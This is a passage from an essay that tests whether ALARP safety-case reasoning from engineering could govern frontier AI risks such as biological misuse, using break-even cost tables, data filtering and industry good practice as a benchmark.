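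Some AI researchers doubt that the exercise is worthwhile. Feakins and colleagues cite Greenblatt's objection that safety cases have bad effects on how people reason and that developers should concentrate on gathering evidence. The Nimrod safety case supports his view, since the project team used it to confirm what everybody already believed. Feakins and colleagues reply that developers gather evidence about risk throughout development when they do a safety case properly, and that Greenblatt is criticising "paper safety", which safety engineers also reject. Their reply describes good practice fairly, but a company that starts its safety case a month before release could still produce only paper safety.

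### Would the method work for smaller harms?

The method works best where somebody can state the largest possible loss. An engineer who uses a model to decide when to inspect a bridge, for example, can say what would happen if the model were wrong. *Is Your Model Risk ALARP?* (2025) applies the principle to complex models, including neural networks, in safety-critical engineering. It defines model risk as the expected harm from wrong or misused outputs, and also considers the model's benefits, so an engineer can compare using the model with the previous approach.

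The first row of the break-even table shows why the limit matters. For an accident that kills 50 people, about 170 accident-free years from comparable operations would let a company reject the £20 million measure. An industry with 50 sites could collect that much evidence in under four years. With such evidence, the test can reject a measure as well as require one. A frontier developer could use it for harms such as wrong advice about mixing household chemicals, where each accident hurts a few people and records exist.

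Critics can answer that the developer releases one model, not a separate model for each harm. The developer could use a careful demonstration for household chemicals to draw attention away from the biological risk. It would also decide, at least at first, which harms count as bounded.

A better reply is that developers can sometimes create the limit. If the model lacked the dangerous knowledge, its biological risk would be much closer to that of a textbook, and ordinary ALARP reasoning would apply again. Righetti lists filtering training data among the measures that can substantially reduce risk while preserving useful capabilities. Feakins and colleagues think filtering cannot remove the problem completely, because of the scale of the data. The company would also have to prove that the knowledge was missing, using tests that might fail to find it.

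### Would it license whatever the industry does?

The most damaging criticism is that the method would approve common practice. The company cannot measure its risk, and its cost comparison either passes every measure or requires a stop. Good practice is therefore the only step with a definite answer, and the companies themselves define it. Their thresholds are nearly identical, so each can cite the others. British law offers some support for this defence, since the employers in the Baker case could rely on an official noise code. An industry taxonomy has much less authority than an official code, but a court with nothing else to consult might give it some weight.

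Defenders can reply that good practice is only the starting point of the demonstration, and that the company would still have to justify every measure it rejected. The break-even calculation shows that the company cannot reject a £20 million vetting scheme on grounds of cost, even if no competitor has one. For cheap measures, the method therefore requires more than industry practice does.

This reply works only if somebody with authority asks the company for its list of rejected measures and knows enough to notice what is missing. SecureBio and other outside evaluators could supply some of the knowledge, but they have no power to demand the list. The defenders might also cite the new testing standards as the beginnings of independent good practice. NTI, a security organisation, and Concordia AI, which works on AI safety in China, have brought together evaluators from China, the European Union,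 Britain and the United States to improve how they test models for biological capabilities. Such groups can agree on how to run and report a test without agreeing on what result is good enough, so a company could follow every step, publish a poor score and still claim to have followed good practice.
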